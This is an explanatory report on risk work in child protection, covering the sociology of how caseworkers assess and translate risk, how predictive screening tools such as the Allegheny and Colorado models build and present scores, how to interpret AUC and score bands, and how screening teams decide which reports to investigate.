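# Risk work in the public sector: how civil servants assess, minimise and translate risk, and how algorithms change that work

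## What risk work is and who does it

Risk work is everyday work organised around the chance of future harm. Social workers do it when they judge whether a child is safe at home, and probation officers when they judge whether someone will reoffend. Sociologists who studied nurses, midwives and doctors gave the term its present meaning in 2016. Researchers who study computing in government then applied it to frontline workers, who deal directly with the public on behalf of the state, whether they are employed by a government department or a contractor. Many of these workers now see a computer-generated score when they make their decisions.

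### A call to a child abuse hotline

*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), a New York Times Magazine article, describes a call that a preschool teacher made to the child abuse hotline in Pittsburgh in November 2016. A three-year-old girl had told the teacher that a friend of her mother's had been bleeding and shaking on the floor of their home. The teacher had seen on the news that the mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. Timothy Byrne, the call screener, searched the county's database and found allegations against the family going back to 2008, including substance abuse by a parent, domestic violence and medical neglect. The agency had substantiated none of them, and the new report did not meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker to the home.

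Byrne still had to record the risk, so he entered "Low risk" for the child's future wellbeing and "No safety threat" for the immediate danger. On his judgement alone, the county would have closed the report without an investigation. But his last step was to run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that the county had introduced that August. It uses local records, including those on jail, psychiatric care, welfare benefits and drug treatment, and it gave this family 19 on a scale from 1 to 20. Byrne was sceptical at first, but he and his supervisor screened the report in for investigation.

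The next morning a caseworker, Emily Lankes, went to see the family. When she got inside a day later, she found little furniture and no beds, but there was food in the refrigerator and the appliances worked. The mother said she was off drugs and attending a treatment centre. Lankes then could not reach her for two months. On 2 February, the centre told Lankes that the mother had failed her three latest drug tests. The agency got an emergency authorisation from a judge and removed the three children from the home that afternoon.

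Byrne had an hour at most for his part of this, and Allegheny's screeners usually take about half an hour. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, watched teams in a Colorado county spend five to ten minutes on each report, with one or two minutes of discussion before the decision. Grimon and Mills (2025), who ran a trial with Colorado social workers, describe in *Better Together?* how one member of such a team of about five looks up a source of records while another types the main points into a shared document. A report closed in error can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can distress a family and damage a parent's job prospects.

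### Translating, minimising and caring

Gale, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a sociology of risk work*, define risk work as "working practices framed by concepts of risk". They argued that sociologists had written at length about how patients live with risk and how organisations govern it, but much less about the people who handle it for a living. They searched eight databases, got few useful results, and then went through seven journals by hand for the years 2010 to 2015. They filled gaps with help from librarians and some Google Scholar searches, and ended up with 53 articles. For each one, they noted how the workers understood what they did and how the article's authors interpreted it. They also recorded the kinds of work involved as verbs, which they sorted into translating risk, minimising risk, and caring in the context of risk.

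Workers translate risk in two directions. Translating down means making general knowledge about a population meaningful to one person. Translating up means turning a judgement about one person into a record that an organisation can store and audit. Byrne translated up when he turned a teacher's story into "Low risk". Lankes had to translate down when the mother repeatedly asked why the agency was investigating her, and a full answer would have included a score built from other families' histories. Gale and colleagues see the difficulty as everybody wanting certainty where there is none. A population figure cannot show what will happen to one person, so workers also rely on intuition and experience, sometimes in support of the official guidance and sometimes against it. Translating up loses nuance when a complex judgement becomes a number. For that point the reviewers cite a Swedish study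 of interviews with children about violence at home, the only article on their list that they classify as a study of child welfare workers. Tailoring the message to the person is not always better. Hernandez compared ways of recommending supplements in pregnancy and found smaller social disparities in uptake where staff gave everyone the same advice.

Minimising risk means acting to make harm less likely. In a clinic that may be a prescription or advice about diet; in Pittsburgh it was a home visit and then the emergency removal of the children. Acting against one risk usually harms something else that matters. The removal protected the children from drug use at home but separated them from their mother. Workers' own disapproval, of obesity or mental illness for instance, also affects how they do this work. Someone must take responsibility for the risk, and Gale and colleagues describe a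 range from the state, which may take charge of the danger itself, to the individual, whom workers then hold to account for their behaviour. The court in Pittsburgh leaned towards the individual when it ordered the mother to get clean before she could have her children back.

Caring covers support for people who face an uncertain future, such as helping them choose or sparing them needless alarm. It is hard to combine with the other two components. Reporting upwards can make a client lose trust in the worker, and pressing for the safest course can override what the client wants. Labelling people "at risk" gives the worker a reason to help them, but it can also make them see themselves more negatively. In the Pittsburgh case, care took place during a compulsory removal. That day, the mother shouted at Lankes over the telephone about the intrusion, then gave her the names of relatives who could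 take the children.

The review applies only loosely to that scene. Nurses appear in 19 of the articles, specialist doctors in 17 and social workers in 5. The most common risks concerned pregnancy and birth. Gale and colleagues did not consider fields outside health, and they suggest these as a topic for later reviews. Most of the articles rest on interviews or observation, so the three components reflect what sociologists of health care noticed, and are little guide to how workers divide their day. Coercion is perhaps a larger gap, because most patients in these studies could decline the tablet or the test, while a parent under investigation has no such choice.

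In social work, Crath, Dixon and Warner (2023), in *Risk at the Boundaries of Social Work*, recall a 1997 argument by Kemshall and colleagues that assessing and managing risk had become the reason social services agencies exist. Alfandari, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Making Sense of Risk*, describe risk replacing need as the main driver of intervention. They say the hard moment of the job comes when a worker must add control to care, or replace care with control, against someone's wishes. The health review describes milder versions of that moment, while in child protection it comes with a court order.

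### Civil servants and discretion

Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) brought the concept of risk work into research on public-sector algorithms with *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*. They analysed caseworkers' notes from an agency that a Midwestern state contracts to serve families, mainly to show how risks change over the life of a case. They write that civil servants do care work in the context of risk, and that they assess, manage and minimise risks and translate them into different contexts. They credit this description to Gale and colleagues, but it differs from the original.

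Assessing and managing risk has become a separate task, whereas Gale and colleagues treated assessment as part of translating up. This helps researchers who study algorithms, because the score comes in during assessment. They can ask how the score of 19 affected Byrne's estimate separately from how it affected the decision to send Lankes. But the separation can make it easy to forget how much translation an assessment already contains. Choosing "Low risk" from a menu, for example, is both assessment and translation.

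Care, meanwhile, has gone from being one of the tasks to being the setting for all of them. This fits Saxena and colleagues' wider complaint that governments now run public services on business models. But if care is no longer treated as work that takes up workers' time, it is easy to leave out when counting what a new tool has changed. The wording may not reflect a considered position, since Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, lists care work among the tasks again and drops minimising.

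The largest change is equating risk work with "human discretionary work". Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose between permitted courses of action in a particular case. The classic account is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), about police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deliver public services in person. Lipsky argued that these workers have to make choices because rules never fit every case and time and money always run short, and that their choices together are in effect the policy the public experiences. Managers can use risk scores to limit this discretion. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), for example, Allegheny County wrote guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest-scoring reports.

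Still, risk work and discretion are not the same. Plenty of risk work leaves the worker little choice. In Grimon and Mills's county, an investigator must fill in risk and safety forms within 60 days, whatever they think of the forms. *Developing a sociology of risk work in client-facing contexts*, a 2018 editorial from the group behind the health review, discusses a study by Turnbull and colleagues of NHS 111, the English telephone line for medical advice. Its call handlers have no clinical training and work through questions on a computer. They had to use common sense to make the program fit real callers, and they felt the responsibility as a matter of life and death. They were doing risk work, yet the system is designed to remove discretion. The editorial avoids Lipsky's word "bureaucrat" partly because client-facing workers differ so much in how much discretion they have. Some discretion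 also has nothing to do with risk, such as a housing officer's choice of which of two equally good flats to offer first. It seems better to say that risk work involves varying amounts of discretion, and to ask in each case how much.

The editorial traces the term to the risk researcher Tom Horlick-Jones, who used it in 2005 to describe what professionals do with the language of risk in practice. In his work on police and health professionals, police officers pursued goals other than reducing risk, and the language of risk let professionals account for their actions in a way their organisation could not fully scrutinise. This makes risk records harder to interpret as data. Byrne's "Low risk" would look the same on the screen whether it was a forecast or the natural entry for a report that gave no legal ground for a visit.

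Michael Power, a professor of accounting, uses "riskwork" in another sense. Power (2014), in *the everyday life of risk management*, writes about back offices, where many people who do not formally work in risk management help to put together an organisation's account of how it manages risk. The analysts who maintain Allegheny's data would be doing riskwork in Power's sense, while Byrne would be doing it in Horlick-Jones's and Gale's.

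### Risk, uncertainty and the tensions between them

Byrne did not know whether the mother was using drugs that week. Such uncertainty is normal in the job, and risk is one way of handling it. *Theorising Risk Work* (Brown and Gale, 2018) begins from the Royal Society's 1992 definition of risk, which is roughly the probability that a particular adverse event happens within a stated period. To estimate this, somebody has to pool many past cases and leave out their individual circumstances. People also use trust, hope and intuition to act without knowing, and most experts combine these with risk. For example, Lankes went to the preschool and thought the little girl seemed fine without estimating a probability.

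The definition leaves several choices unstated. Somebody decides which event counts as adverse, which people and events are alike enough to group together, how long the period is, and how to read the resulting figure. Brown and Gale, following earlier work by Bob Heyman, call these values, categories, time frames and probabilities the fault-lines of risk, and expect tensions over them to emerge when a worker applies the figure to a person. In Allegheny, Erin Dalton, a deputy director of the county's human services department, complained to Hurley that screeners want to look at the immediate allegation and not at the child's risk a year or two ahead. That disagreement is partly about accuracy and partly about the time frame, which no test of the tool's accuracy could settle.

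Brown and Gale's framework places the worker in the middle of a triangle whose corners are risk knowledge, interventions and social relations. Using risk knowledge to choose an intervention means applying a group's average to one member of the group, a problem they call an ecological fallacy. Statins lower heart disease across a population, but a family doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient will benefit. A related problem is Heyman's "inductive prevention paradox", in which acting on a risk gradually undermines the knowledge that justified acting. If families with a certain history always get help, and the help works, that history will come to look harmless in the records.

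The tension between interventions and social relations is moral, because acting on a risk passes judgement on someone and changes how they deal with the worker afterwards. This can also affect what the service knows. In a study that Brown and Gale cite, Dutch child-health professionals knew that the wrong word at the wrong moment might lead a family to break off contact, and the service would then lose sight of the child. Something like this may have happened in Pittsburgh. After one visit the mother stopped answering, so the agency knew less than before. Lankes's supervisor, Liz Reiter, told Hurley that not getting into a home is itself a red flag, so the visit may have produced part of the evidence for the removal. Or the mother may have been avoiding everyone because she was using drugs again; we cannot tell which from the case.

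Workers under these strains may start to doubt whether the risk knowledge is true, whether the intervention is legitimate, or whether their dealings with clients are authentic. Often these doubts don't arise, because workers assume that the scientists know best, their caseload leaves no time to argue, or clients go along with the intervention. Chivers found another way of avoiding doubt among British health and social care practitioners, including social workers, whom the government's Prevent strategy requires to look for people at risk of radicalisation. They recast the duty as ordinary safeguarding, and many could put its conflict with their professional values out of mind until a real case came up. The framework helps raise questions like these but is less useful for ruling anything out, since it is consistent with both tensions that surface and tensions that stay hidden. Its examples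 also come almost entirely from health and social care.

### Checklists and predictive models

Frontline workers get formal risk knowledge through two main kinds of tool. A checklist instrument is a form with fixed questions whose answers are combined by a set rule, such as adding them up, into a risk level. A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past administrative records to estimate the chance that a particular event will be recorded in the future. The model that Zytek and colleagues studied in Colorado uses 461 items, such as the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court involvement, to estimate the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. The worker sees only a number from 1 to 20. Both kinds of tool produce a risk score, which is the number or band given to a person or case.

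Checklists, like algorithms, can be based on statistics. Actuarial checklists take their questions and weights from data on past cases, while others use questions that a group of experts agreed to ask. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that child welfare agencies had used actuarial tools for a couple of decades before machine learning drew attention to the subject. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) adds that agencies seldom have a coherent plan for fitting their various tools together. Saxena and colleagues report an American Civil Liberties Union survey which found that agencies in 11 American states were using predictive analytics by 2021.

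Who supplies the answers matters for risk work. A worker using a checklist does the translating up, question by question, and can see what goes in. When the worker uses a predictive model, other people have already done the translating up, often years earlier and for other purposes, in a jail or a benefits office, and the worker receives the result. Hurley estimated that Byrne would have needed hours to find the records behind the score of 19, and even then would not have known which of them mattered most. This is a strong argument for the model, but it is also why the worker finds the score hard to question.

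During an initial investigation, child welfare workers fill in questionnaires about parents and children, and the answers then become data for predictive models (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System*, 2020). *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) describes two such assessments, the AAPI, which covers parenting attitudes, and the NCFAS, which covers family functioning. Their designers meant them to help caseworkers choose services and goals for a family, but agencies later used the scores to predict risk. A caseworker who recorded a family's problems in full, hoping to get them more help, could therefore have raised their risk score.

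Descriptions of what a model predicts can be imprecise. Allegheny County's web page for the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* refers to the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. An Associated Press investigation, which the Pulitzer Center published, is more exact: the tool predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care in the two years after an investigation. Placement is something the agency asks a court to order, so it is not the same as harm to the child.

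## What a risk score measures and how to read one

The score of 19 that Timothy Byrne saw in Pittsburgh meant that the family's records resembled those of families whose children had often gone into foster care. Before a tool can produce such a score, someone has to choose which event to predict, which facts to predict it from, which past cases to use, how much weight to give each fact and where to divide the results into bands. These choices limit what a worker can conclude from the score.

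### Scoring by checklist

Most American child welfare agencies still score risk by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare. The brief advocates predictive models instead, and criticises hand-scored forms as slow to complete, open to human error and poor at prediction. In August 2026 the ACF gave $6 million to ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, to pilot such models (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026).

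More than 30 states have adopted a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, or WARM. A caseworker rates a list of factors, such as the caretaker's stress and how often abuse has happened, and gives the case an overall rating from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). In Washington State, the agency could close a case rated 2 or lower without anyone meeting the child, but an investigator had to interview the child and the caretaker face to face if the rating was 3 or higher.

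*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) analyses this form statistically, using 2,000 Washington cases. Each case had WARM ratings and the caseworker's narrative notes, which an earlier research team had turned into numerical codes. Eleven risk factors appeared in both, and the two often disagreed. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that factor in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27% for economic hardship and 23% for a lack of basic resources. On children's ability to protect themselves, the form sometimes showed more risk than the notes. In 45% of the cases where the notes described no risk on this factor, the form recorded a moderate risk or worse.

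According to the study, these percentages are not error rates, because the same caseworker produced both documents. A caseworker may rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, then write in the notes that the danger has passed because the caregiver has acted to protect the child, and both entries can be right. But developers have mostly built their algorithms on the forms and ignored the notes, so the algorithms use the high rating without the explanation.

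The study also used a regression to find which ratings went with a high overall rating. "Cooperation with agency" had the largest odds ratio, 1.52, meaning that each step towards worse cooperation raised the odds of a higher overall rating by about half. Ratings of cooperation also rose and fell with ratings of parenting skill, nurturance and protection of the child. Caseworkers base all of these ratings on their own impressions, and parents have no say in them. A parent who resents the visit may therefore get worse ratings for parenting. This could have happened to the mother in Pittsburgh when she stopped answering.

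However, the overall rating came from the same caseworkers as the separate items, so the regression mainly shows how caseworkers reach a judgement. It cannot show whether uncooperative parents go on to harm their children more often than others do.

### How the Colorado model produces a score

In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a model calculates the score from records the state already holds, without anyone filling in a form. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, who had also built Allegheny's tool, made the model.

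The developers first needed an event to predict. Much maltreatment is never recorded, so they used a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm people care about. They chose removal from home within two years of a report. Officials have some discretion over removal, but Grimon and Mills describe it as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data. The developers then took about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014 from the trial county and other Colorado counties. Each record covered one child on one report and showed whether the agency later removed that child.

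The score is based on several hundred predictors, which cover the ages of the people in the household, their earlier contact with child protection and some dealings with social services. Earlier contact accounts for most of the score's predictive power, although 29% of the children in the trial came from families with none. The developers left out race, ethnicity and disability. They also had to leave out the new allegation, such as a caller's account of a bruise that morning, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state's servers.

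*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) lists 460 predictors for a related model in Douglas County, a rich suburb of Denver. Of these, 218 concern public benefits, 155 child welfare history, 51 age and gender, 26 the people named on the current report, and 10 open cases. The county's computers linked a person to their history only when name, date of birth and social security number all matched, so the model could miss a stepfather's history if the caller didn't know his date of birth. The developers checked the matching for 8,117 people and found it very good, but they still suggested extra rules, which the county adopted.

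Both Colorado models use logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The computer chooses the weights that best fit past cases, under a constraint called the lasso, which limits the combined size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The result is much like a very long checklist, with answers taken from databases and points based on past cases. In Douglas County, a more complicated method that combines many decision trees was more accurate, but the developers preferred the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

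Finally, the developers divide the probabilities into 20 bands. In the Douglas model, each band holds 5% of the reported children in the greater Denver area, so a child who scores 20 is among the 5% with the highest predicted risk in that area. Douglas County has more low scores than high ones because its families are typically at lower risk than families elsewhere in the area. Workers in the trial county see a score for every child on a report, with the highest score shown most prominently.

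### What an AUC of 0.76 means

Developers usually sum up a model's accuracy with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen child who went into foster care within two years than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The trial county's model scores 0.76, so it ranks such a pair correctly about three times in four.

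The AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of children in which exactly one goes into care. Screening teams get one report at a time, and the AUC does not give them the chance that this child will go into care. It also does not change with the base rate, which is how common the predicted event is in the whole group. A model for an event that happens to one child in three could have the same AUC as a model for an event that happens to one in three hundred, but their scores would mean very different things.

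A risk model can have a high AUC and still miss many of the cases it is meant to find. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit of a national model in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for the risk of entering a programme that separates them from their families. Their organisation, Eticas, finished the audit in 2020, but the bodies that commissioned it never released it. The model had an AUC of 0.94, but it failed to flag about one in four of the children whom the state separated.

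Most of its alerts must also have been wrong. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, and the system suggested alerts for the top 5%. Among 100,000 children, that means 300 separations and 5,000 alerts. The system flagged 73% of the separated children, so about 219 of the 5,000 alerts, or one in 23, would concern a child who was later separated.

The Latin American model's AUC of 0.94, against 0.76 for the Colorado model, does not show that it was the better model. Most of the 3.9 million children it scored were never at risk and were easy to rank low, whereas the Colorado model has the harder job of ranking only children whom somebody has already reported. This difference is a more likely reason for the high AUC than the rarity of separation, which is the explanation Galdon Clavell and Magaard give. Rarity alone does not affect how a separated child ranks against one who stayed at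 home.

### Reading a 15 and a 20

Besides the score, the Colorado tool displays an estimated chance of removal in a corner of the screen. Suppose that 1,000 reported children were spread evenly over the 20 scores, with 50 at each. The published rates would then give these results:

| Score | Chance of removal within two years | Children out of 50 who go into care | Children out of 50 who do not |
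|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5% | probably none | 50 |
| 15 | 14% | 7 | 43 |
| 20 | 48% | 24 | 26 |

Even at a score of 20, only 48% of children are removed, so the best single guess for any child is that they will not be. The score is still informative, since a child at 20 is about a hundred times as likely to go into care as a child at 1. But risk does not rise in proportion to the score. A score of 15 is three quarters of 20, but the removal rate at 15 is 14%, less than a third of the rate at 20. Workers in the trial knew that the relationship was uneven, but Grimon and Mills found that the workers seem to have discussed only the score in their meetings, and not the percentage.

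Risk scores help least in the middle of the range, where decisions are hardest. The trial county investigates about 30% of reports. If it went by the score alone, it would investigate the top six bands, from 15 up, and would have to treat all 50 children who score 15 the same way. Visiting all of them would reach the 7 who are heading for foster care along with 43 who are not, and closing all the reports would miss the 7. The score cannot separate the two groups. Some of the 43 visits would still be useful, because a family can get help that stops well short of removal, but the score does not measure that benefit.

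Information from outside the records, most obviously the new allegation, can separate children with the same score. If an allegation is three times as common among children who later go into care as among other children with the same score, it triples the odds of removal. At a score of 15, the odds rise from 7 to 43 (a 14% chance) to 21 to 43 (about one in three). At a score of 1, the same allegation would raise the chance from 0.5% to only 1.5%. The law may still determine whether there is an investigation, whatever the odds. In Colorado, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no history. A long history does not justify one if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

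The 48% is also a group average, so like the average benefit of statins, it does not settle any individual case. One child may score 20 because the agency removed an older brother last year, and another because a hostile relative has reported the family many times. The Douglas model, at least, counts earlier reports whether or not anyone investigated them. Like Byrne, workers would have to look up the records to find out what lay behind a particular child's score.

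Group rates also go out of date. In the trial, about 2% of the children went into foster care, or 20 in every 1,000, which is fewer than the 24 at score 20 alone in the example above. A shortage of high scores cannot explain the gap, because 28% of the trial's children scored between 16 and 20, slightly more than an even spread would give. Shorter follow-up explains part of it, since the trial lasted 17 months and many children were followed for much less than two years. Removals were probably also rarer than in the records from 2010 to 2014, or rarer in this county than in the others. If so, the percentages on the screen were too high, even if the model still ranked the children in roughly the right order.

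The Latin American developers left out children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, when they trained and tested their model, but the system still scored these children every month.

### What past decisions put into the score

A child's removal is an official decision, not a measure of harm. Allegheny's web page blurred this difference, as did a report on the tool's methods (Allegheny County, 2019), which refers to "a safety issue so significant" that it led to placement. Children can also suffer serious harm but never enter care because the agency has no capacity, a judge refuses removal, or nobody reports the harm.

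The audit found that the Latin American model used separation as its proxy because it could predict separation better than the other four candidates, not because separation was closest to a violation of children's rights. Predictability is a doubtful reason for choosing an outcome, because officials with regular habits are easy to predict whether or not those habits are good. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the model directed caseworkers towards children who resembled those in past caseloads and away from children the state had never noticed.

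Past decisions also affect what happens to children afterwards, and therefore the outcomes on record, as in Heyman's inductive prevention paradox. Zhang and Coston (2026) call this decision dependency in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. Suppose 100 children have identical records, and 30 of them would come to harm if nobody visited. Past screeners sent someone to 80 of the children, and the visits prevented half of the harm in that group. In total, 18 children were harmed, 12 who were visited and 6 who were not. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk at 18%. This is E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome Y for people with records X. A screener deciding whether to close the report needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if nobody steps in, which is 30% in this example.

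One remedy is to train the model only on cases where nobody stepped in. This works only if some children with each kind of record went without a visit and if, among children with the same records, the choice of whom to visit had nothing to do with how much danger they were in. The second condition is hard to believe in child protection, because screeners choose largely on the basis of the allegation, which the Colorado records do not contain.

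Analysts who leave the work to a language model may not learn about decision dependency. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for a child welfare model. Without a hint, none of the six older models accounted for decision dependency. The five newer ones accounted for it in 23% of answers, and in another 57% they mentioned it but supplied code that didn't account for it. With full instructions, nearly all the answers were right.

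The Douglas County model predicts removal within 24 months if the county investigates a report. A high score therefore means that a visit would be fairly likely to lead to removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues also tested removal within 12 months, and a new report within 12 or 24 months if the county did not investigate. Screeners who are about to close a report usually worry more about what will happen if nobody visits. Knowing either risk would not show how much good a visit would do.

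Removal rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, found that a removal followed 13% of the reports it investigated and 8% of those it did not, and took this as a sign that screening could be more accurate. It may well have been right, but the 13% partly reflects what the investigators did, because an investigation can cause a removal by uncovering danger or prevent one by getting the family help.

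Racial patterns enter the score in the same way. In Grimon and Mills's trial, Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children with similar risk scores, although this finding rests on only 170 Black children. Each investigation leaves a record, and the predictions depend mostly on records of this kind. Leaving race out of the predictors therefore doesn't remove racial patterns from the score. The Latin American developers left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risks than others. The gap may partly reflect real differences in need, but the omission made it harder for users to monitor. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction.

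Developers often check whether a score means the same thing for each group. In the Douglas model's test data, Black children and other children with the same score went into care at about the same rate. But if agencies removed Black children too readily, a model that reproduced that pattern would still pass the check. Zhang and Coston describe a health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Its cost predictions looked accurate for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

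Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore looked at an outcome closer to harm, namely severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents more than 60 days after a scored report. Children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a fatal or near-fatal incident. Among Black children the ratio was 1.4, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 3.87. There were too few cases to show whether the score is less informative for Black children, but the developers advised that screeners should know of the possibility.

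Grimon and Mills had better data for this purpose because they could use hospital records, which the developers never had. Among children whose scores the workers could not see, those with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. The pattern held across racial and ethnic groups, for boys and girls, and for richer and poorer families. So a high score carries information about danger to the child, even though the developers fitted the model to the agency's own decisions. Hospital visits for injuries fell when workers could see the scores, a result that the next section examines.

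### One proxy, two kinds of risk

Two Danish projects both used placement outside the home as the proxy for maltreatment, but made opposite choices about whom to score and when. Ratner and Elmholdt (2023) studied them in *Algorithmic constructions of risk*, using project documents, press coverage and 15 interviews with nine of the people involved.

The first was a research project based in Aarhus. When a teacher or doctor notifies a Danish municipality of a concern about a child, a caseworker has 24 hours to judge how serious it is. One of the social work researchers called these judgements "guesswork". The team trained a model on 195,639 notifications to produce a score from 1 to 10. It used 66 variables from child protection files that caseworkers could already open, and the caseworker was to receive a list of these variables with the score. The model scored children whom somebody had already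 reported, and was meant to make caseworkers' existing judgements more consistent.

Managers in Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, thought that notifications came too late and wanted to find families before a child showed any symptoms, perhaps even before the birth. A newborn has hardly any records, so the model had to rely on the parents' records. It was to combine 44 indicators from nine data sources, including unemployment, substance abuse and missed dental appointments. A social worker would review each family the model flagged before offering voluntary help. Every family in the municipality would have become a possible case. Ratner and Elmholdt describe the Aarhus model as a way to manage uncertainty in a judgement that people already make, and the Gladsaxe model as an attempt to prevent future problems before anyone has seen signs of them.

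Neither model was used in casework. After a controversy in the national press, the government refused Gladsaxe the exemption it needed from data protection law. The Aarhus team decided in 2022 to test its model only on invented cases, after a public dispute over its legality. The study is therefore good evidence of what the designers intended, but no evidence of how caseworkers would have used the scores.

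Ratner and Elmholdt deliberately set accuracy aside, but their distinction affects it because the base rates differ. Placement in care must be much rarer among all the children in a town than among those whom a teacher or doctor has reported. A Gladsaxe model that ranked families as well as the Aarhus model ranked notifications would still have raised many more false alarms for each child who later went into care. Social workers would probably have spent much of their time deciding which flags to ignore, without a report from anyone who knew the family.

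## Deciding which reports about children to investigate

Outside schemes like the one in Gladsaxe, child protection work begins when somebody reports a concern about a child. Workers then decide whether to investigate the report ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). According to Grimon and Mills, there are four million such calls a year in the United States, concerning a tenth of the country's children. In the Colorado county where they ran their trial, families often never find out about a report that the agency screened out. The agency may learn that it made a mistake only if somebody reports the child again or the child is badly hurt.

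### From the call to the decision

Many callers are legally required to report suspected abuse or neglect. In Kentucky, this duty applies to every adult, as Downs and Barbee (2025) explain in *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools*. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, three quarters of reports come from school staff, police officers, medical staff and others legally required to report. A hotline worker records the allegation, and in most cases a team considers it on the next weekday morning.

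A report must first pass a legal test, which is separate from how much danger the child is in. According to *C2.2 Reports Not Accepted for Assessment/Investigation*, the Kentucky Department for Community Based Services' guidance for its social workers, the department accepts a report only if the alleged abuser was in a caretaking role. If a caller accuses a neighbour with no caretaking role, the social worker notifies the police and the prosecutor instead. The exceptions are reports of human trafficking and female genital mutilation, which the department accepts regardless of who is accused.

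In December 2025, an oversight committee of Kentucky's legislature asked its staff to describe the whole screening process. The result, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 2026), lists two further conditions, on the child's age and on whether the department can locate the child. The worker then fills in an intake form from a family of checklists called Structured Decision Making. The Kentucky Department for Community Based Services' *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria* divides the form into two parts, one on whether to accept the report and one on how quickly to respond.

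The worker first sets aside reports that the form's rules close automatically, and reports that need some response other than an investigation. For the rest, the worker records which kinds of maltreatment the caller alleges, and the rules turn these entries into a recommended decision. Some cases require a consultation before the decision becomes final. Similar steps then determine the response time. Most of the judgement therefore comes early, when the worker translates the caller's story into entries on the form. If the worker doesn't enter an injury as a possible sign of abuse, it is unlikely to affect later steps.

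Colorado counties typically have a team decide which reports to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of these meetings in Douglas County, the Denver suburb with the 460-predictor model, where the teams are called RED teams, for "read, evaluate, and direct". A team first looked up the parents' criminal records and the family's earlier contact with child protection, which took 3.1 minutes on average. The members then read the new report (4.5 minutes) and discussed it until they agreed whether to send an investigator (2.8 minutes). Including other steps, a report took 12.15 minutes on average, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. The few that took less than five minutes mostly concerned families without any history, and allegations that were in the past or clearly too minor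 to act on.

English social workers have faced similar time pressure without any algorithm. For *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (2010), Karen Broadhurst and colleagues observed the staff who received referrals in several local authorities. At the time, the government expected a decision on each referral within one working day and an initial assessment within seven. Staff who could not keep up shortened the queue by, for example, sending a referral back with a request for more information or pointing the family to another service. Broadhurst and colleagues argued that the deadlines and the computer system that enforced them made mistakes more likely, although the government had introduced both to make children safer. The study shows how such mistakes can arise, but the researchers did not count them.

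### What makes a report hard to judge

Eiermann and colleagues traced most of the difficulty in Douglas County to ambiguous information. Callers often did not know or mention key details about the child or the alleged harm. One report described lacerations that might have come from scratching, although nobody could rule out abuse. The team could not examine the child or question the caller, and the rules did not let it put off the decision until it knew more.

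A parent fighting for custody has a motive to exaggerate, but may also be the only adult who has seen what happens at the other parent's home. The teams trusted health workers and police officers, and repeatedly doubted young children and adults going through a divorce. They had some reason to trust the police, since agencies confirm a high share of police reports. But if workers close other people's reports more readily, they also find out less often whether those reports were true.

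A long family history can be as hard to use as a missing one. One worker mentioned a case with 29 "priors" (earlier dealings with the authorities). Some may show a lasting danger, and others may concern a problem the family has since solved or a parent who has moved out. The team had about three minutes to find the ones that mattered for the new allegation.

Even when the facts are clear, workers have to decide whether they amount to maltreatment. Parents' drinking came up often in Douglas County, but the teams did not usually think it justified an investigation. One worker said it would be different if a child reported that a parent was driving her while drunk. In a case of suspected neglect, a worker argued for closing the report because the boy did not seem malnourished, had small pieces of soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school that day. The law does not set a clear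 threshold for neglect in such cases, so another team could reasonably have investigated.

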